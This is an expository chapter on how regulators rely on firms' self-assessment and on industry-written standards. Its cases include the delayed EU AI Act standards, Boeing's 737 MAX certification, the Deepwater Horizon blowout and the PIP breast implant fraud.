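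### What has to stand behind a firm's declaration

To check a firm's assessment of its own product, an agency has to know that the product exists and what the firm has declared about it. The FDA often doesn't know this for food ingredients. The agency also needs a standard precise enough that a declaration can be shown to be false. "Generally recognized as safe" leaves far more room for argument than a limit on grams of pollutant per mile. AI developers who report on the safety of their own models often choose the tests themselves.

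When a firm assesses itself, somebody outside it must be able to observe how the product performs in use, under conditions the firm can't predict. Police, insurers and lawyers notice car crashes without any effort by the agency, but nobody notices a single car's excess exhaust, so the agency has to measure it. Energy Star had less outside evidence to rely on when it accepted fictitious appliances, because it seldom asked for data that anyone outside the firm had checked.

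Being caught also has to cost a firm much more than it gained, because it may never be caught. Plosser and Santos note that the bank capital rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly. If regulators only made a bank correct its future estimates, the bank would keep what it had already saved.

Even a large penalty comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for a washing machine that uses too much electricity, but much less so for a bank whose failure could bring down others. If the worst outcome is irreversible, an agency needs some check before the product goes on sale, even if it leaves the rest of the assessment to the firm.

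The agency also needs some of its own experts. NHTSA, for example, needs engineers who can tell from a crash report that the airbags should have opened.

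## Who writes technical standards and how long it takes

Private committees write most of the precise standards that agencies need for checking firms' declarations, and many committee members work for firms that will have to meet those standards. The agency gets a detailed text that engineers understand, but it has little control over when the text arrives.

### From a proposal to a legal rule

Standards committees decide by consensus. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, defines consensus as agreement by more than a simple majority of the interests directly affected, and requires the committee to consider every objection and try to resolve it.

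A European standard starts with a proposal or, if it is to support EU law, with a request from the European Commission. National standards bodies nominate experts, who write a draft in a working group. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through their national body. After the experts deal with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the draft. If they approve it, CEN or CENELEC, the European bodies they belong to, publishes the standard.

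A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the law and listed its reference in the EU's Official Journal. That listing creates the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can withdraw the reference, but it can't rewrite the technical content.

An agency can't make good use of its power to reject a standard if it can't judge the text. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that late rejections and revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards. It is using its own staff to assess the standards for artificial intelligence. Seven officials have registered as observers on the drafting committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with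 the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together, while there was still time to fix them.

An American agency usually proposes to incorporate a particular edition of a standard into a regulation, takes public comments and then issues the rule. If the standards committee publishes a better edition a year later, the old one remains the law until the agency completes another rule-making. Some editions have stayed in force for decades.

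### Commercial conflict and delay

Agreement takes longer when members have money at stake. Simcoe measured this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version 2012) at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the rules computers follow to exchange data over the internet. The IETF began in 1986 as a forum mainly for academic and government researchers. People from private-sector organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 percent by 2001.

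Simcoe followed 2,601 proposals that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by a group's "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

Commercial groups might have had harder problems to solve. To allow for that, Simcoe compared the standards with the informational and experimental papers the same groups publish. These papers go through the same review as standards, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of document, while a commercial fight should delay only the standards.

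Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard, compared with the unendorsed papers. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months. Simcoe's other estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest for applications and other areas where firms were innovating quickly, and close to zero in some of the older parts of the network.

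Commercial conflict explains only part of the slowdown. The average time for a standard grew by 49 days a year, but the time for unendorsed papers, which nobody had much reason to block, also grew, by 31 days a year.

Commercial participation wasn't random either, though comparing standards with unendorsed papers rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. IETF members told Simcoe that contested standards sometimes ended up as unendorsed papers, which would make the estimate too low.

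Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal until the others give up. The delay may be worthwhile if the sponsors of better proposals hold out longer, because it then helps select a good one. But the harm from delay can outweigh the improvement, in which case choosing a proposal at random on the first day would be better. They suggest that a neutral outsider who can break deadlocks may do better than either approach, even without knowing which proposal is best.

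Internet standards often determine whose technology wins, while safety standards more often determine how much every firm must spend. The 7.8-day figure therefore won't apply to a safety committee, but firms in both settings have a reason to hold out.

### The standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records most of the dates below.

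| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, due in August 2025 |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
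| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the first standard |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect |

The August 2025 deadline was unrealistic when the Commission set it. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026. The committee had also started work more than a year before the law was final.

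Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, lists other reasons for the delay, including the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, and requirements that no international standard covered. JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation, also had to reach agreement among its members. Smith describes heated disputes over its working methods and the rules for taking part.

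The emergency measures relaxed the consensus process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves months, but a company could spend a year complying with a standard that the committee already knows has faults.

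The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have gone through a vote anyway. The stage record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists formal approval as closing on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) says the standard took legal effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the original request.

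By then the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Most of them were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing the delayed standards as one reason. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

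A private committee's delay thus helped postpone a public law by a year or more. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. If firms expect lawmakers to wait for the standards, those that want to avoid the rules have less reason to compromise. No evidence shows that anyone on JTC 21 delayed the work to avoid the rules.

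As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development. EN 18286 took about four months to go from the vote to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to approve the rest by the end of July 2027 for them to have legal effect when the first high-risk rules apply, and companies would have no time to adapt. The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose AI models and instead points developers to a code of practice. On 7 October it proposed changes to speed up European standardisation and give smaller firms more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

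### Who takes part, and who gets their way

Experts draft European standards in working groups. Consumer groups and trade unions can argue for changes there, but only the national standards bodies vote on the final text.

Estimates of who sits on JTC 21 differ. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members and found that 55 percent represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from academia and 9 percent represented civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts may have classified self-employed consultants differently, and the questionnaire covers only the people who answered it.

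Nobody outside JTC 21 could repeat Simcoe's study of commercial conflict at the IETF, which was possible because the IETF's mailing lists are open to everyone. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body nominated each expert but not who employs them, and the European Commission (2025) confirmed that the committee's minutes and lists of participants are not public.

A seat is also of little use to an organisation that can't afford to send an expert. For example, an expert who gives one day a week, 40 weeks a year, at €600 a day would cost an employer €72,000 over three years, before travel. A large company can easily spend that to influence a rule that affects its main product, but a charity would need to spend it on each of several working groups at once.

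The EU pays some of these costs. Its grants, which cover work on standards of every kind, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for an environmental coalition, €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. The grants have had some effect. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every group, though the environmental coalition mostly follows the work. The Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process still hold these organisations back.

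People without a commercial stake may also have less to bargain with. At the IETF, standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again compared with unendorsed papers. Simcoe suggests that such authors, unlike companies, can't trade favours across several standards or offer patent licences. The effect was smaller within working groups, where it could have been due to chance.

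Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. The FDA faced the same choice between excluding people with conflicts and keeping their expertise on its panels. But publishing the names of the experts' employers would exclude nobody, unless some experts would rather leave than be identified.

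How a country organises its standard-setting also affects how well its firms do internationally. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Western Europe about international standard-setting and found that European firms generally did better on product standards. Each European country has one main standards body that collects its industry's views and speaks for it internationally, while American firms work through hundreds of competing bodies. American firms often learned of a proposal too late to change it easily, and then had to pay to redesign their products.

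Büthe and Mattli tested their explanation on accounting standards, where the United States has a single dominant body and Europe was more fragmented. American firms had the advantage there. This reversal is good evidence for their explanation over the simpler one that European firms cared more or knew more, although companies' own reports of their influence are an imperfect measure.

### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

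When an industry agrees on its own standards, they may be only as strict as its least careful members will accept. The US Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), also the industry's main lobbying group. In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil.

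The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in *Deep Water* (2011), its report to the president, that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API) had compromised the institute as a writer of safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The government based its own rules on those standards, so its rules had the same weaknesses.

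On the day of the blowout, it mattered that neither the regulations nor any written industry protocol required a negative-pressure test or explained how to run or interpret one. The test lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew ran one before leaving the well. The readings showed that the well wasn't sealed, but the crew convinced themselves that it was.

Better standards might not have prevented the disaster, since the commission also blamed poor management at BP and its contractors. The regulator was short of trained staff and had tried for years to make companies adopt formal safety-management systems. API had published a recommended practice for such systems in 1993, but it remained voluntary until after the blowout. The commission noted that between 2004 and 2009 workers died more than four times as often, per hour worked, in American waters as in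 European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway made each operator justify the safety of its own installation, so the difference in death rates is evidence against the American system as a whole, not only its standards.

This is a stronger case for capture than most by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because API openly opposed stricter rules. But consensus can produce weak standards without lobbying, because a committee that needs nearly everyone's agreement has to satisfy its most reluctant members. An agency can treat such a standard as a minimum and add to it if its staff know enough to see what is missing.

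The commission recommended a new industry safety organisation, separate from API. The industry set one up in 2011, inside API.

### Agreeing on procedures instead of results

Despite this record, agencies have good reasons to use industry standards. Practitioners know which tests give repeatable results and which requirements a factory can meet. Companies also tend to follow standards they helped write. When many countries accept the same standard, companies don't have to test the same product several times. An agency that wrote every standard itself would also be slow, and might specify something that nobody can build.

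Committees can agree on procedures more easily than on results. A limit on how often an AI system may make a certain error would immediately show which companies fail it. Fewer companies would fail a requirement to have a documented process for managing errors, and a committee can write that requirement even if nobody yet knows how to measure the error well.

EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with legal effect, is procedural. It describes a quality management system, which is how an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The committee focused on procedure because the Act itself requires such a system. Still, a company could meet the standard in full and sell an AI system that performs badly. The standards on accuracy, robustness and data, where results matter more, are among those still unfinished.

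Even a procedural standard can have the wrong aim. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, already existed, and accepting it would have saved a lot of time. The Commission rejected it because its overall purpose and its idea of risk differed from the Act's. Broadly, ISO's management standards deal with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. Someone comparing only the two documents' headings could easily have missed this difference.

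Requiring procedures isn't necessarily lenient. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) argues that this approach suits cases where firms differ widely and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) found that American factories whose states made them plan how to reduce pollution cut toxic releases by more than other factories did. The factories reported those releases themselves, but the study at least had a result to measure, which agencies don't yet have for many risks from AI.

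### Laws that people must pay to read

Standards bodies sell their documents, including many that have legal force. DIN, the German member of CEN, priced its edition of the draft standard EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). A large company can easily afford that, but a small one may need dozens of standards, and a citizen who wants to know what the law requires might not buy even one.

In Europe, the dispute depended on whether a harmonised standard is law. James Elliott Construction, a builder, had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building in Dublin, and the contract referred to a European standard. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, even though a private body wrote it. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for four standards,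 mostly on toy safety. In 2024 the court ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether such standards can be protected by copyright.

American courts have reached a similar position through copyright law. In 2002 a federal appeals court sided with Peter Veeck, who had put two Texas towns' building codes online. It held that a model code becomes law that anyone may copy once a town enacts it, but it distinguished laws that only refer to an outside standard. In 2023 another appeals court ruled that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org to post, for free, standards that federal regulations incorporate by reference. It didn't decide whether those standards lose their copyright. The standards bodies had predicted serious losses but hadn't shown that the free copies cost them much.

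Standards bodies' worry about money is reasonable. If sales collapsed, they would have to rely on membership fees, which come largely from industry, or on government grants. Free access could then make drafting more dependent on the companies the standards affect, unless the public paid. An agency that needs a standard could buy the right to publish it, which would probably cost much less than writing its own.

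These rulings cover finished standards. The Commission maintains that drafts, minutes and membership lists are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court of Justice had taken no position on such documents. The Ombudsman concluded the inquiry on 25 November, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman judged the Commission's review of AI standards meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open about how they write standards.

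## What accident investigations found

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing employees had approved much of the new aircraft on behalf of the company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The fullest account of how that happened is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected some 600,000 pages of records. They could often establish from these records who knew what and when, which statistics about assessors rarely show.

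### How Boeing employees acted for the regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work to people outside the agency for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who often worked for the manufacturer but dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it delegates to the company instead. An experienced company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA.

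Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then called authorised representatives, who judged whether designs and tests met federal rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. There were more than 60 representatives for every engineer. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities.

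Communication between the representatives and the FAA's specialists also went through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA had wanted fewer individual queries, but this arrangement made it harder for a worried representative to talk to the agency.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32 percent). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). A share that high wasn't unusual; in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

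Which tasks the FAA delegated mattered more than how many. The agency had meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. It at first kept the safety documents for the MAX's new flight-control software, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

### What the FAA didn't know about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some extreme situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight, until the pilots lost control.

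The House committee found several occasions on which people at Boeing knew something important about MCAS that the FAA, or the relevant part of it, didn't:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the decision.
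- One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it.
- In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and made it more powerful. It didn't update the affected certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw its representatives, which learned of the change only after the first crash.
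- In June 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard about the concern.

Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that its staff had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the staff had agreed to use it only inside the company.

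The FAA also failed to share information between its offices. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell the other offices. The group responsible for pilot training didn't know that the software had become more powerful when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three months after the first crash. The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded in an audit that weak guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software, according to AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

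The FAA's draft review found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the rules. If that was right, a second assessor who checked the design against the same rules might also have passed it. To catch the danger, someone had to ask whether the rules covered what the software could do.

### Specialists who knew and lost the argument

FAA managers didn't overrule their specialists on MCAS, because the specialists never understood it well enough to object. They overruled them on other matters.

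One dispute concerned the cable that moves the MAX's rudder. If an engine broke apart, fragments could cut it. In 1989, fragments from a DC-10's engine cut the lines that worked its flight controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing. The FAA had warned Boeing in 1997 that new engines on the 737 would require another look at the problem.

In 2016 at least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a plan that would let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. In January 2017 a panel of experts sided with them, as did the safety board that had convened the panel. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed its procedures and closed the matter, although at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended otherwise.

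Another dispute was over lightning protection on the larger Boeing 787. Boeing stopped fitting protective copper foil to part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA agreed to the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019, because its experts feared that lightning could ignite the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later.

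Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and neither the cable nor the foil played any part in the MAX crashes. But the specialists had been right earlier about the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed putting them in a steel box in case of fire. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that no box was needed. After two batteries burned or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel box.

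These cases call for different remedies. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over MCAS but lost real authority, and more engineers with better access to Boeing's data could have helped it understand the software. On the rudder cable, the FAA already had the expertise, and its managers chose not to follow it. More engineers wouldn't have changed that decision, but requiring managers to answer the specialists' objections in writing might have.

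The committee blamed "regulatory capture". This accusation has better evidence than most, because Boeing's own records show the company trying to limit scrutiny of MCAS. But Carpenter and Moss also require proof that the industry's efforts caused the shift in policy. Congress had authorised delegation and the FAA was short of staff, so the agency might have delegated much of this work even if Boeing had never pressed for it.

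### How much pressure the representatives felt

Many accounts of the crashes cite two figures from a November 2016 Boeing survey, both of which are in the House committee's report. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. The report says in one place that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, but in another that they had perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim.

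A little over 520 people responded, about a third of Boeing's representatives, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Even if no other representatives had felt pressure, the 39 percent who reported it would be more than 200 people, or at least 13 percent of all representatives. Four-fifths of those who reported pressure had faced it more than once.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That isn't very reassuring when 29 percent worried about what would happen if they did. Respondents also mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role, so managers could create pressure without asking anyone for a false approval. The committee looked only at Boeing, so it couldn't tell whether other manufacturers' representatives felt less pressure.

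In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited took part.

### The safety record in delegation's favour

Defenders of delegation could cite a strong safety record. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent over 20 years, while manufacturers were doing more of the certification work. In May 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told foreign regulators that American airlines had carried seven billion passengers on 90 million flights in ten years with one death. Even the Department of Transportation's inspector general began its critical audit by noting the FAA's excellent historical record.

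The record shows that delegation on this scale need not lead to frequent crashes. It also makes a return to full government review hard to justify, since the FAA would need far more engineers and would have to hire many of the best from the manufacturers.

But the record can't show that delegation made flying safer. Pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and cockpit warning systems improved during the same years, and many of the aircraft in service had been certified long before. Elwell's figure also covers only American airlines, so it excludes the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes, which involved an Indonesian and an Ethiopian airline.

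A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary also partly defended the process. Experts told it that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, instead of as a variant of the 737, would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer design. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because variants can avoid some newer safety rules. The committee did accept that regulators should look harder at the combined effect on the crew of many small changes made over decades.

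### The 2020 law and the return of authority to Boeing

Congress responded to the failures in the history of MCAS with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a large aircraft manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Those employees may speak directly to FAA staff, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information critical to safety, including details of any software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical features.

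The law could not guarantee independence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee said that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator trials of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which took place before the MAX returned to service. The inspector general's audit of February 2021 found that Boeing's structure still did not ensure that representatives were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

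In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

This failure was in the building of one aircraft, not in the design of the model. The FAA approves a design with a type certificate and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. It had been issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, so a government inspector, not a Boeing employee, had cleared the aircraft that lost its panel. An inspector at the end of the production line can't see missing bolts behind a cabin wall, so taking back the final check did nothing about a mistake that workers had made earlier and unintentionally hidden.

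The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month after the accident, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* recounts, and agreed to an increase in October 2025 (Fortune (2025) reported that its oversight would not change). It has also returned the final check to Boeing in stages:

| Date | Who issues airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX |
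| 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787, because of production faults |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA alternate weekly for some aircraft of both models |
| July 2026 | Boeing resumes for all aircraft of both models |

When the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternating weeks, it said its inspectors would have more time to watch critical stages of assembly, where somebody might have noticed the missing bolts. The arrangement also let the agency compare its own certification with the manufacturer's, which few regulators can do. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

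This evidence is useful, and better than Boeing's own assurances, but it has limits. The FAA's announcement did not include fault counts. Boeing knew it was being tested and had much to gain from being careful. Dangerous faults may also be so rare that an eight-month comparison would miss a real difference.

Boeing has therefore recovered its old role in checking finished aircraft, but the FAA has kept more of the work of checking designs. It approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' responses and other novel or critical matters, and had required changes to the software, the crew alerts and the engine's anti-ice system. It approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October, after nearly 1,000 test flights by Boeing's count (Boeing, 2026). Ryan (2026)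 noted in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

Closer review probably accounts for only some of those years. The anti-ice system could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine, so Boeing had to redesign it regardless of who reviewed it.

### Breast implants that passed every audit

The representatives at Boeing worked for the company they assessed. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had an outside assessor, called a notified body. From 1997 this was the German company TÜV Rheinland.

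PIP had approval to fill its implants with a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper gel of its own, made from industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured earlier and more often than those of other makers.

TÜV reviewed the design file and checked PIP's procedures for making and testing the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before each visit. The audits therefore covered procedures that PIP followed only in its paperwork and a gel that it mostly didn't use.

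French surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures and reported them. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. As with Volkswagen's diesel cars, the problem was discovered through products already in use. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The FDA inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. This suggests that the factory could look worse to another inspector, but the comparison is limited because the visit concerned a different product and couldn't have uncovered the fraud over the gel.

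Because PIP went bankrupt, patients sought compensation from TÜV, which argued that PIP had deceived it as well. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, which showed how little approved gel the company bought.

In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They did have to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a product might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages depended on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because nobody had established that TÜV had such evidence. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified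 body can in principle be liable to patients.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

These rulings suggest that the threat of liability may do little to deter a lenient assessor. After PIP, patients waited more than a decade for rulings that differed between two neighbouring countries and depended largely on how little the law had required the assessor to check.

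### The queue for European certificates

The EU replaced its device laws with a stricter regulation in 2017. The new rules required more clinical evidence and applied to products already on sale as well as new ones. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again.

About 80 notified bodies were certifying devices in 2012, but by the end of 2022 only 36 had qualified under the new regulation. Some of the others had already left after checks became stricter in 2013. The changes were meant partly to remove the weakest bodies, and the fictitious hip implant had shown that some should go. But fewer assessors now had to do more work on each file, and manufacturers needed new certificates to replace nearly 23,000 old ones.

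By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. At that rate, the Commission expected about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, when the last of the old certificates were due to expire. Doctors warned that hospitals could lose devices with small markets, such as catheters for operating on newborns' hearts, because manufacturers might decide recertification wasn't worth the expense.

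The EU responded by moving the deadlines:

| Law | New rules apply from | Old certificates usable until |
|---|---|---|
| Original regulation, 2017 | May 2020 | May 2024 at the latest |
| Amendment, April 2020 | May 2021 | May 2024 at the latest |
| Amendment, March 2023 | May 2021 | End of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices, end of 2028 for others |

The 2020 delay was a response to the pandemic, and the 2023 delay was a response to the queue for certificates. To use the longer deadlines, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. Some high-risk devices can therefore stay on sale under the old laws' certificates until the end of 2027, more than 17 years after inspectors found the silicone at PIP.

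In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and notified bodies would review them at intervals based on risk. Notified bodies could make fewer routine visits and do some of them remotely, and small companies would pay lower fees. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the plan.

Some of this seems sensible, since reviewers who are renewing the certificate of an old product with a good record could be looking at a new one instead. Remote visits are harder to defend after PIP, which hid drums of silicone from visitors and could have hidden them more easily from a camera.

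Much of the delay arose because the EU raised the standard for assessors and increased the amount of work at the same time, before it had enough qualified assessors. Letting old, low-risk products keep their certificates longer from the start would have shortened the queue without bringing back lenient notified bodies. Nobody yet has good evidence on how many injuries the stricter rules have prevented, or how many patients have gone without a device they needed.

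### What accidents can't show

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, which makes it easy to blame whatever the cases have in common, even if it is common everywhere. If manufacturers do 94 percent of certification work, as four American ones did in 2018, and are exactly as careful as the FAA, about 94 percent of the faults that get through will still be in delegated work, assuming faults are spread evenly. Showing that delegation makes approval less reliable requires comparing the rate of faults in delegated work with the rate in the agency's own work, and accident reports seldom contain either rate.

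Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After MCAS brought down two aircraft, a 2016 email about repeated activation looks like a warning that Boeing ignored. Its engineers exchanged thousands of emails about hundreds of systems, and many of the concerns they raised presumably never led to a problem.

Statements made before an accident are better evidence than those made afterward, because hindsight can't have shaped them. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff warned in writing against trusting a company with so much money at stake to check itself. They predicted that audits after approval would probably miss unsafe features. The inspector general had reported in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks. However, the unions had an interest in keeping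 their members' work, and people easily forget similar warnings about changes that went well.

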